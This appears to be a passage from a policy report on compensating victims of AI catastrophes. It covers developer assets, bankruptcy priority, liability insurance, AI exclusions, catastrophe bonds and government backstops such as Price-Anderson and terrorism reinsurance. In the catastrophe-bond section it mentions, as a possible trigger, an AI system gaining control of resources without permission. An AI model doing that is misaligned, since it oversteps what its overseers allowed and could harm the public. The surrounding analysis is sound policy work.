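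| Suppliers' claims | Victims collect in scenario B ($150 billion owed) | Victims collect in scenario C ($5 trillion owed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| $300 billion | $67 billion | $189 billion |
| $680 billion | $36 billion | $176 billion |

The suppliers' claims matter most in scenario B. Anthropic's cash could cover all the damages in that scenario, but if the company went bankrupt, victims might get less than a quarter of what it owed them. In scenario C, the victims' claims are so large that the suppliers' claims barely reduce the victims' share, so the size of the computing commitments makes little difference to how much victims could collect after the worst catastrophes.

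### How borrowing can shield assets from victims

Before anything goes wrong, companies can also reduce what victims could collect. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) reports that New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. A taxi company's most valuable possession was its medallion, the license to operate a cab, which was worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that a victim who seized one would get little after the debt was paid. Some large fleets also split into many companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded $3.2 million to a man permanently disabled in an accident, but he settled for $132,000.

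The economists Che and Spier illustrate this with a simplified taxi business. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which will bring in $200 of income. There is a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the medallion secures the loan, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victim gets the $200. If the victim ranked ahead of the lender, the victim would get all $500. The lender would then charge about 11 percent interest to cover the risk, while a secured lender would charge none.

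Securing the loan therefore costs the victim $300 if there is an accident. The chance of an accident is 1 in 10, so the average cost is $30. The entrepreneur gains the same $30 through cheaper borrowing.

Now suppose the entrepreneur borrows $500 against the whole business and takes the extra $200 out of the business. After an accident, the lender is entitled to all of the business's assets, so the victim gets nothing.

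This works only if the borrowed money leaves the company. If the $200 stays in its bank account, the victim can claim it. Che and Spier list several ways to get the money out, including dividends, share buybacks and higher salaries. Courts can reverse some payments to shareholders if the company was insolvent at the time, but only if the payments were made within the last few years.

Che and Spier find that, for a given amount of borrowing, secured debt makes owners more careful, because lower interest payments leave them with more to lose. But owners who can use secured debt to shield assets have a reason to borrow more than the business needs.

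There is little sign that Anthropic is doing this on purpose. It has raised most of its money by selling shares, and Mowshowitz calculates that it had kept $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the public offering. But some of the equipment it depends on belongs to others. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a loan of roughly $36 billion to a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Cheap financing is reason enough for such a deal. Still, people harmed by an Anthropic model could not claim the chips. Che and Spier similarly note that machinery a company has sold and leased back falls outside its bankruptcy.

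Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. Apart from cash, its main assets are its models, its software and its name. After a catastrophe, buyers might not want the model that caused it, and a government might not let them run it.

### When a parent company's wealth counts

Whether victims can collect from a parent company depends on which company the law holds responsible. Google builds its Gemini models itself, so a successful claim over Gemini would be against Google. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet but earns nearly all of the group's revenue, so victims could reach most of Alphabet's wealth. Meta also builds its models itself, as Microsoft does with the models it sells under its own name.

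If the developer is a separate subsidiary, limited liability usually protects the parent. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about pollution from a chemical plant, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary that runs a plant, but is liable if it runs the plant itself. By the same reasoning, a parent whose own engineers decided to release a dangerous model could be liable for that decision, even if the product carried a subsidiary's name.

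Victims would be less certain to collect from SpaceX than from Google. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. If SpaceX itself had built or released the model that caused the catastrophe, victims could claim the value of its rockets and satellites. If a separate subsidiary had done so, they would have to show that SpaceX was directly at fault or persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil and hold SpaceX liable for the subsidiary's debts.

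Victims would have even less access to the assets of a minority shareholder. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization. If OpenAI caused a catastrophe, Microsoft could lose an investment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but that loss would not compensate the victims. Google and Amazon, which own shares of Anthropic, are in the same position. Victims could not collect much from OpenAI's nonprofit parent either, since its main asset is its stake in OpenAI.

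Large shareholders might still be liable for their own conduct. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If one of these companies ignored clear warnings that a customer was using a model on its servers to plan an attack, victims could sue it for negligence, and all of its assets would be at stake if they won. It is hard to say how often such a claim would succeed. A parent or investor can also promise to cover a developer's liabilities, or pay voluntarily to protect the rest of its business, but victims cannot count on either.

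### Two payment ceilings

It is useful to have a low and a high estimate of what victims could collect from a developer, before insurance or government money.

The lower ceiling, for the liquid funds of one leading developer, is $200 billion. This is Anthropic's total of just under $250 billion, rounded down to allow for fees, recent spending and the costs of bankruptcy. Suppliers' claims are not deducted, so victims could well get less. Ortutay expects Anthropic to run through its cash quickly unless it raises more, given the payments it has promised. But if its revenue keeps growing, it could have much more than $200 billion in a few years. The $200 billion figure is already too high for most other developers.

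The upper ceiling is $1.5 trillion, the market value of Anthropic at its offering price. Victims could collect that much only if the company kept all of its value after the catastrophe and they received all of it, which is very unlikely. The figure is also generous for Alphabet, even though Alphabet's market value is higher, because it is about nine times the cash that Alphabet's operations generated in 2025. Both ceilings would cover scenarios A and B, but even the upper one would leave $3.5 trillion of scenario C unpaid.

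## How much would insurers pay?

Insurers would pay very little of the damages from an AI catastrophe. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of coverage for AI risks, or 3 percent of the damages in scenario A. Trout took $20 billion to be about the most coverage that commercial insurers will offer one company. Even that much would raise the lower payment ceiling only from $200 billion to $220 billion. Insurance may matter more for its effect on developers' behavior, since an insurer that could lose money on an accident has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

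### How liability insurance works

A liability policy pays the damages a company owes to other people, up to a limit. The company pays a premium every year and usually pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible. Suppose a company has a policy with a $10 million limit and a $1 million deductible, and a court orders it to pay $50 million. The company pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the company still owes the remaining $39 million.

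Few insurers will risk hundreds of millions of dollars on one customer, so large companies buy a stack of policies that brokers call a tower. To get $300 million of coverage, a developer might buy twelve layers of $25 million from different insurers. If it then owed $100 million, the first four insurers would pay in full and the other eight would pay nothing. Insurers near the top charge less per dollar of coverage because they pay only if the damages exceed all the layers below theirs.

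Insurers also buy their own insurance from reinsurers. An insurer that sells a $25 million layer might keep $5 million of the risk and pay reinsurers to take the other $20 million. Reinsurance lets insurers sell larger policies than they could support alone, but victims still cannot collect more than the $300 million of coverage the developer bought.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Imagine an insurer with 10,000 business customers, each of which has a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million fire in a given year. The insurer expects 100 fires, costing $100 million. If the fires are independent, the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130, so $130 million is enough to pay the claims nearly every year.

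Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, with a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fault that costs each of them $1 million. The average loss is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion, about 77 times what it needed for the fires. Insuring twice as many businesses would double that bill to $20 billion, whereas with fires, more customers make the average cost more predictable.

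Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company that used a faulty AI agent, but not thousands of simultaneous losses at companies that relied on the same provider. Reinsurers manage a similar problem with hurricanes by spreading their business around the world, so that premiums from Japan help pay for damage in Florida. This would offer less protection against the failure of a widely used AI model, which could cause losses in both places at once.

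Insurers also need to know roughly how likely a loss is before they set a premium. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that insurers cannot price extreme AI accidents because the technology changes too fast to have a stable record of past damages. An AI catastrophe is therefore close to a textbook uninsurable risk, meaning one whose possible losses are too large, too correlated or too hard to price for insurers to cover.

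### What developers have bought

Anthropic warned prospective investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

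Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic's experience with a much smaller claim is stronger evidence. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, and its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. That settlement was less than a sixth of the damages in scenario A.

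Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses with no upper limit. If someone sued a customer over a model's output and won $2 billion, an uncapped indemnity could require Anthropic to pay all of it. If Anthropic went bankrupt, customers with such claims could compete with the victims for the same money.

OpenAI's coverage is known only from anonymous sources. According to Dey's (2025) Reuters summary of a *Financial Times* story, people familiar with the policy said OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks. Another person said the figure was much lower. All of them agreed that the coverage fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI then faced, which were mostly about copyright. OpenAI may have bought more insurance since the report came out in October 2025.

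OpenAI had also considered setting money aside in a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. OpenAI had roughly $60 billion from investors to draw on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A captive would not raise the maximum OpenAI could pay, because the money in it would be OpenAI's own. It might still help victims by keeping OpenAI from spending that money on computers.

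Bought insurance has one advantage over a developer's cash. In a US bankruptcy, the payout from a liability policy generally goes to the people harmed, and suppliers get no share. In scenario B, if suppliers claimed $680 billion and the developer had $200 billion, victims would collect about $36 billion without insurance. Another $20 billion from insurers would raise that to about $52 billion.

### Why ordinary policies are dropping AI

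Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays if a customer slips on a wet floor or a product injures someone. Older policies did not mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for an AI accident that it never considered when it set the premium. The industry calls this silent coverage.

Many insurers are now trying to stop covering harm from AI. Verisk, which writes the standard forms behind much US liability insurance, offers wording that excludes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. A second form applies the exclusion to products a company has sold. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover executives and professional mistakes, which removes any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI. AIG and three other insurers have also filed exclusions with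 state regulators.

An insurer can do this without a new law. The exclusion takes effect when the customer renews the policy, as *The coverage gap* notes, and many businesses renew every year, some perhaps without noticing the change. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most businesses haven't checked theirs. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing for the same change in August.

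Not all insurers exclude AI losses yet. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organization, read the policy forms that insurers had filed with US regulators. Some insurers cover AI losses, some exclude them and most have taken no position, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. The researchers identified the silent group by elimination, so they may have overestimated its size. Insurers that specialize in unusual risks often don't have to file their forms, so the researchers would have missed any exclusions in unfiled forms.

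A policy that doesn't mention AI gives a victim little assurance of being paid, since the insurer may dispute the claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that insurers have mostly not charged for the AI risk they carry under such policies. A large loss would therefore fall on insurers that had collected no premiums for it, and would probably lead more of them to exclude AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, would prefer narrower wording and thinks broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

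Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions to find where coverage stops. They sorted the threats into four tiers: those that policies expressly cover, those that policies may cover without mentioning them, those that insurers exclude, and those outside conventional private insurance. Scenarios C and D would presumably belong in the last tier.

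Insurers have also excluded other catastrophes. Many US insurers excluded viruses from business policies after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and most courts upheld their refusal to pay when Covid-19 closed restaurants and shops. Insurers commonly exclude war, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. If a foreign government used an AI model to cause the blackout in scenario B, the exclusion for state attacks could apply even if the AI exclusion did not.

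In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) worries that companies will be slower to adopt AI without insurance, and proposes four government measures to build a stronger insurance market. Exclusions also affect victims. If a hospital relies on a model that recommends fatal doses, the patients' families could sue the hospital, whose insurer would normally pay. But if the hospital's policy excludes AI, the families have only the hospital's own assets and whatever they can recover from the developer. Victims' compensation therefore depends more on the developer's ability to pay when other companies' policies exclude AI.

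A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. AIUC, the company Trout joined, has advertised up to $50 million of coverage for losses that AI agents cause, and Armilla, another specialist, has offered up to $25 million. According to *The coverage gap*, specialist insurers believe they can keep the risk manageable by defining coverage narrowly and requiring customers to govern their AI systems properly. These policies could be useful to a company whose customer-service agent wrongly promises refunds, but $50 million is 0.5 percent of the damages in scenario A.

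### What the whole industry could pay

Limits on individual policies are small partly because insurers choose to risk only a small part of the industry's money on any one developer. Reinsurers worldwide had roughly $750 billion of capital in 2025, which is the amount they could lose before running out of money to pay claims.

The table compares the damages in each scenario with three amounts: the coverage OpenAI reportedly had, Trout's estimate of the most one company could buy, and everything reinsurers have.

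| Money available | Scenario A ($10 billion) | Scenario B ($150 billion) | Scenario C ($5 trillion) | Scenario D ($500 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 3% | 0.2% | 0.006% | Almost nothing |
| $20 billion | All | 13% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| $750 billion | All | All | 15% | 0.15% |

The last row is hypothetical, because the same $750 billion also backs policies for hurricanes, earthquakes, plane crashes and many other risks, and no reinsurer would commit all of its capital to one event. US property and liability insurers have about $1 trillion more in capital. If they and the world's reinsurers spent all their capital on scenario C, about two-thirds of the damages would remain unpaid.

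Past losses are a guide to how much insurers can pay and stay in business. Hurricane Katrina cost them about $65 billion in 2005, or roughly $100 billion in today's prices, and remains one of the largest insured losses from a single event. The largest liability loss is probably from asbestos claims, which have cost US insurers around $100 billion over several decades. Some insurers failed during that time.

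Scenario B is larger than either, but it isn't far outside the industry's experience. Verisk estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide, including $117 billion in the United States, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. That is an average over many simulated years, and actual losses vary widely. Insurers can plan for losses on this scale because millions of households and businesses pay premiums and most years bring many separate disasters in different places. A $150 billion liability policy for an AI developer would have only one customer paying premiums.

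Some victims of scenario B would have their own property insurance, which might pay for ruined equipment. That would compensate them sooner, but it would not reduce what the developer owes, because an insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's claim and sue whoever caused the damage. The developer would then owe the insurers, and its payment ceiling would not change.

Insurers could offer more coverage if someone else covered the largest losses. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US Treasury that private reinsurance cannot overcome the limits of cyber insurance, and asked for a federal program to supplement it. The money could also come from investors.

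### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return in exchange for the risk of losing their money in a disaster. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers proposes that developers issue them for AI catastrophes.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of protection. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to hedge funds and other investors. The separate company holds the money as collateral in safe assets such as Treasury bills. Each year the developer pays the investors a fee called a coupon, much as it would pay an insurer a premium. The contract defines a trigger, the event that counts as a catastrophe. If the event happens, the separate company releases some or all of the $100 million to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. If it doesn't happen before the bonds expire, the investors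 get their money back.

Victims would not depend on an insurer's ability to pay, because the collateral is already set aside. But the contract would have to direct the money to them, because if it went to a bankrupt developer, suppliers and other creditors might share it.

The size of the coupon depends on how likely investors think a loss is. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the collateral a year, which would fit a 1 in 50 chance of losing everything. Investors want more than that because they dislike uncertainty, so the proposal adds four to six times the expected loss:

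coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral each year.

On $100 million of bonds, the developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year.

Defining the trigger is harder. A bond that pays when a court awards damages would pay for the right events, but perhaps years later, and a bankruptcy would stop most of the lawsuits it depends on. A bond tied to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, could pay quickly. But that event might happen without hurting anyone, or a catastrophe might happen in some other way. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it.

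Investors might also be reluctant because an AI catastrophe would probably make share prices fall. Hurricanes rarely do, which is much of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers replies that investors could bet against technology shares at the same time. That could protect an individual fund, but someone else would have to take the other side of the bet.

The proposal supposes that five large developers each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. At coupons of 10 to 14 percent, that would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral for all five. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and wider participation. Even $5 billion would cover only half of scenario A and about 3 percent of scenario B.

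Developers could afford to pay more than $10 million, which is about what Anthropic took in every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But covering all of scenario B on the same terms would require coupons of $15 billion to $21 billion a year, or 22 to 31 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The price would fall if investors thought a catastrophe was much less likely than 1 in 50, but investors would still have to put up $150 billion, more than twice the roughly $60 billion invested in all catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025.

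### Can insurers make developers more careful?

An insurer can change its customers' behavior even if it pays for only part of the harm. Suppose it charges a developer $30 million a year, but only $20 million if the developer installs a system for detecting dangerous uses of its model. If the system costs $5 million a year, the developer saves money by installing it, even if it doesn't care about the victims and couldn't have paid them. The insurer can also inspect the developer's safeguards, refuse to renew the policy or make precautions a condition of coverage. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends setting such conditions instead of exclusions.

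Insurance can lead to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Shavell's power company, for example, stopped training its staff well once it had insurance. Trout asks when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect, making accidents rarer or less harmful than they would be without insurance.

Trout thinks insurers can do the most good where companies would otherwise take far too little care, for example because they cannot pay for the harm or are racing competitors, and where insurers have both the means and the incentive to change that. He thinks insurers have less to add where a company mainly hurts its own customers, who can leave, and more to add for catastrophes that strike outsiders. A developer whose chatbot gives bad tax advice will lose business, but the people at risk from an engineered virus may never have bought anything from the developer.

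Trout doubts that the market will produce this kind of insurance on its own. He favors a legal requirement that leads to a single specialized insurer for the few largest developers, covering only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want them inspected. Critics have found that insurers elsewhere underprice risk to win customers from one another, and a single insurer would avoid this problem.

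Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with a pure captive, which is an insurer that covers only its owner. No outsider loses money if a pure captive ignores a danger, and its managers ultimately answer to the company they are supposed to inspect. BP insured itself through a captive called Jupiter, whose limit was $700 million when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The disaster cost BP more than $60 billion. BP was rich enough to pay, but no outside insurer with billions at stake had been checking how it drilled. Captives can buy reinsurance, which would bring in an outsider. Captives are already growing quickly as a way to insure the physical risks of AI data centers, according to Naik's *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (2026).

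The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more skeptical. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the history of cyber insurance, which many people once expected to make companies more secure. Insurers often relied on questionnaires that told them little about a customer's actual defenses. They also struggled to learn from attacks. In an earlier study with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case the victims of a breach used the report in court. Insurers had been selling cyber policies for about two decades when ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020 and they began to insist on basic precautions such as a second login step.

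Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants requires its members to belong to the institute and uses the inspectors' ratings when it sets premiums. It has a few dozen reactor sites to watch, and an accident at any one could cost it billions.

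Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies and very large possible losses, so an insurer could afford to study each developer closely. But AI models change every few months, and an insurer would have little experience of which precautions prevent a catastrophe. Lawyers would have the same reasons to keep damaging findings out of writing. Trout's specialized mutual therefore seems more promising than commercial insurance, although nobody has tried it for AI. His employer sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in the answer, but his proposal would give most of this business to a new insurer.

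Even a diligent insurer can lose no more than its policy limit. If it sells $500 million of coverage, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $5 trillion. It would gain from making accidents less likely, but it would have no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that only keeps a $1 billion accident from becoming a $5 trillion one.

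## Would governments pay the rest?

The US government would probably spend heavily after an AI catastrophe, but no law entitles the victims to anything, and much of the money might go to other people. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion of relief during the Covid-19 pandemic, almost as much as the damages in scenario C. Most of it went to households, businesses and state governments to keep the economy going. A family that lost someone could claim up to $9,000 toward the funeral, whereas the damages in scenario C include $5 million per death. Deterrence depends less on how much the government spends than on who gets the money and whether the developer pays anything for it.

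### Relief, rescue and advance cover

Relief goes to the victims, while a rescue goes to the company to keep it in business. Advance cover is a promise, made before any accident, to pay some of the damages. Suppose a developer has $200 billion and owes victims $500 billion:

| What the government does | Government pays | Victims get | Developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200 billion | $200 billion |
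| Gives victims the missing money as relief | $300 billion | $500 billion | $200 billion |
| Rescues the developer and leaves it with $50 billion | $350 billion | $500 billion | $150 billion |
| Covers all damages above $50 billion, free of charge | $450 billion | $500 billion | $50 billion |

Victims do equally well in the last three rows, but the developer has much less to lose in the last one. Relief doesn't change the developer's loss, and it doesn't raise the payment ceiling because the government does not pay relief on the developer's behalf.

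Advance cover can make a developer more careful if the government charges for the risk. Suppose the accident in the table has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the developer could halve that chance. With no government money, halving it would save the developer an average of $100 million a year. With free cover, it would save only $25 million. The cover would cost the government an average of $450 million a year. If the developer had to pay a fee equal to that cost, halving the risk would also halve the fee. The developer would then save $250 million a year in total, the same as if it could pay the whole $500 billion itself. Trout's proposal for compulsory government cover relies on fees of this kind.

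Relief can also come with conditions that help the company. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a law gave US airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. The law also set up a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead. Anyone who took the money gave up the right to sue the airlines, and nearly all the families took it. A government can instead bill the company, as the United States billed BP for the response to the Deepwater Horizon spill.

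### How the United States covers nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act combines private insurance, a charge on the whole industry and a limit on liability. The owner of a large nuclear plant must first buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The requirement was $450 million until January 2024.

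If the damages are higher, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. The American Nuclear Society says the two layers total about $16.1 billion per accident. The operators' part is therefore about $15.6 billion, or roughly $165 million for each of 95 reactors. That is more than the $13 billion given in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, partly because regulators adjust the contributions for inflation every five years.

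Reactor operators pay only after an accident, and they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Together they would pay about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years. Spreading out the payments protects the operators' finances but could delay compensation to victims.

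The operators owe nothing for damages above $16.1 billion. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. After a $50 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and the operators $15.6 billion. The victims would depend on Congress for the other $33.9 billion, about two-thirds of the total.

After a $50 billion accident, the operator responsible would contribute the same $165 million per reactor as every other operator, or 0.3 percent of the damage. It would also lose its plant, and the other operators have a reason to inspect that plant because they share the bill. But the liability payment alone gives the operator little reason to prevent such an accident.

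Nobody knows how Congress would act, because no US nuclear accident has ever used up the private insurance. The largest claims came from the Three Mile Island accident and totaled about $71 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The government has also covered nuclear risks itself. It used to sell operators an indemnity for a fee based on the plant's maximum power output, and Trout points out that an operator could not reduce the fee by running the plant more safely. The government still pays the damages for contractors who run nuclear sites for the Energy Department. It tries to keep them careful with fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for managers who knowingly break the rules, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). Such fines and penalties could work for AI too, but only if regulators knew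 which rules to write.

If the nuclear fund existed for AI, it would cover all of scenario A and about 11 percent of scenario B.

### Terrorism reinsurance

The government also shares losses with insurers after terrorist attacks. Insurers began excluding terrorism from business policies after September 11. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer businesses terrorism coverage, and the Treasury pays part of the losses after an attack (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

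The Treasury pays only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the previous year's premiums on the kinds of policies the program covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's remaining losses. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government would pay the other $800 million.

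The program caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year, and neither has to pay more than that. The government charges nothing in advance, but the law requires it to recover some of its spending later through a surcharge on business policies.

When the federal terrorism insurance program lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically and made coverage almost impossible to get, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The program now runs until the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). As of July, the Senate had not yet acted on the bill.

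The program would do little after an AI catastrophe. An accident would not qualify, because the Treasury has to certify an act of terrorism. An attack by terrorists using an AI model might qualify, but scenario B would exceed the cap by $50 billion. The program generally follows the terms of the underlying policies, so it would not help a business whose policy excludes AI.

Still, it shows that insurers will cover a risk they would otherwise refuse if the government takes most of the largest losses. A similar program for AI would probably get more victims paid. But the program would give developers no new reason to be careful unless the government charged for the risk.

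### Bills that would reduce what developers owe

A legislature can protect developers without spending money by reducing what they owe and leaving victims with the loss. Illinois lawmakers considered this in 2026. According to a Wired report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Senate Bill 3444 would have protected frontier AI developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

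Recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence, because it generally means the developer knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Under the bill, a developer that was negligent but not reckless could have owed $495 million if its model killed 99 people, at $5 million per death, but nothing if the model killed 100. Such a developer's payment ceiling would be zero in all four scenarios.

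OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology (Fortune, 2026). Weil told Fortune that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a very weak requirement. He is right about the exchange, because publishing a safety report costs a developer very little compared with the damages it would no longer have to pay.

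The bill was still in a Senate committee in April and faced a deadline of April 24, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. By early June the legislature had passed a different AI bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits, as IAPP's *A View from DC* notes.

Federal proposals are narrower or go in the other direction. S. 2081, introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity for some errors that arise when professionals use their products. A developer would have to publish the model's specifications and known limitations, and would lose the immunity if it was reckless, according to Congress Docket. The AI LEAD Act, introduced that September, would instead create a federal right to sue developers, and it has a section on unconscionable limits on liability, according to the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

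In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also protect auditors from liability when they inspect large developers, though IAPP does not describe any such protection for the developers. Bills that haven't passed both chambers will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

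Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe related White House recommendations on cyberattacks, made in November 2026, as protecting AI developers from damages. They call this kind of help a covert bailout, the law professor Cheryl Block's term for propping up companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. But a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a more limited proposal, under which companies that voluntarily report incidents in good faith would get at least 12 months of leniency from regulators. If that summary is right, victims could still sue.

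### Do developers expect the government to help?

Most of the evidence comes from one week in November 2025. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (quoted in Tangermann, *No Bailouts*). She was talking about loans for data centers. With a federal guarantee, lenders would have gotten their money back even if OpenAI couldn't pay, so they would have charged less interest. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

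David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He added that the country had at least five major developers and "If one fails, others will take its place", according to The Blaze. He also doubted that anyone had been asking for a bailout. Other officials said the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

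OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* points out that OpenAI had already asked for other federal support, including manufacturing incentives for AI data centers and equipment.

Friar's remark is weak evidence about catastrophes, since a company can want cheap loans without expecting anyone else to pay for its accidents. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that appeared the same week, Altman said he thought the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, although he did not expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear power. He later explained that he had meant disasters such as a huge cyberattack, which only a government could deal with. He was predicting public help after a catastrophe,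 which could equally mean relief for the victims or a rescue of OpenAI.

Since then, President Trump has talked about the government owning part of the industry. In June 2026 he said a public partnership with AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, though Anthropic was staying out of it (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). Sacks, who had left office by then, warned against nationalization. Trump was still considering stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in October (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

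Public ownership could make a rescue more likely. If a taxpayer-owned fund held $50 billion of OpenAI shares, letting the company fail would cost the fund up to $50 billion, and officials would have to explain the loss.

Casar (2026) and 12 other House Democrats want to rule out a rescue in advance. In late October, they introduced a resolution against using emergency loans, debt guarantees or cash to save insolvent AI companies. They want those companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and federal help to go to the people harmed. The resolution is about a market crash, but its wording would also apply to a developer bankrupted by damages.

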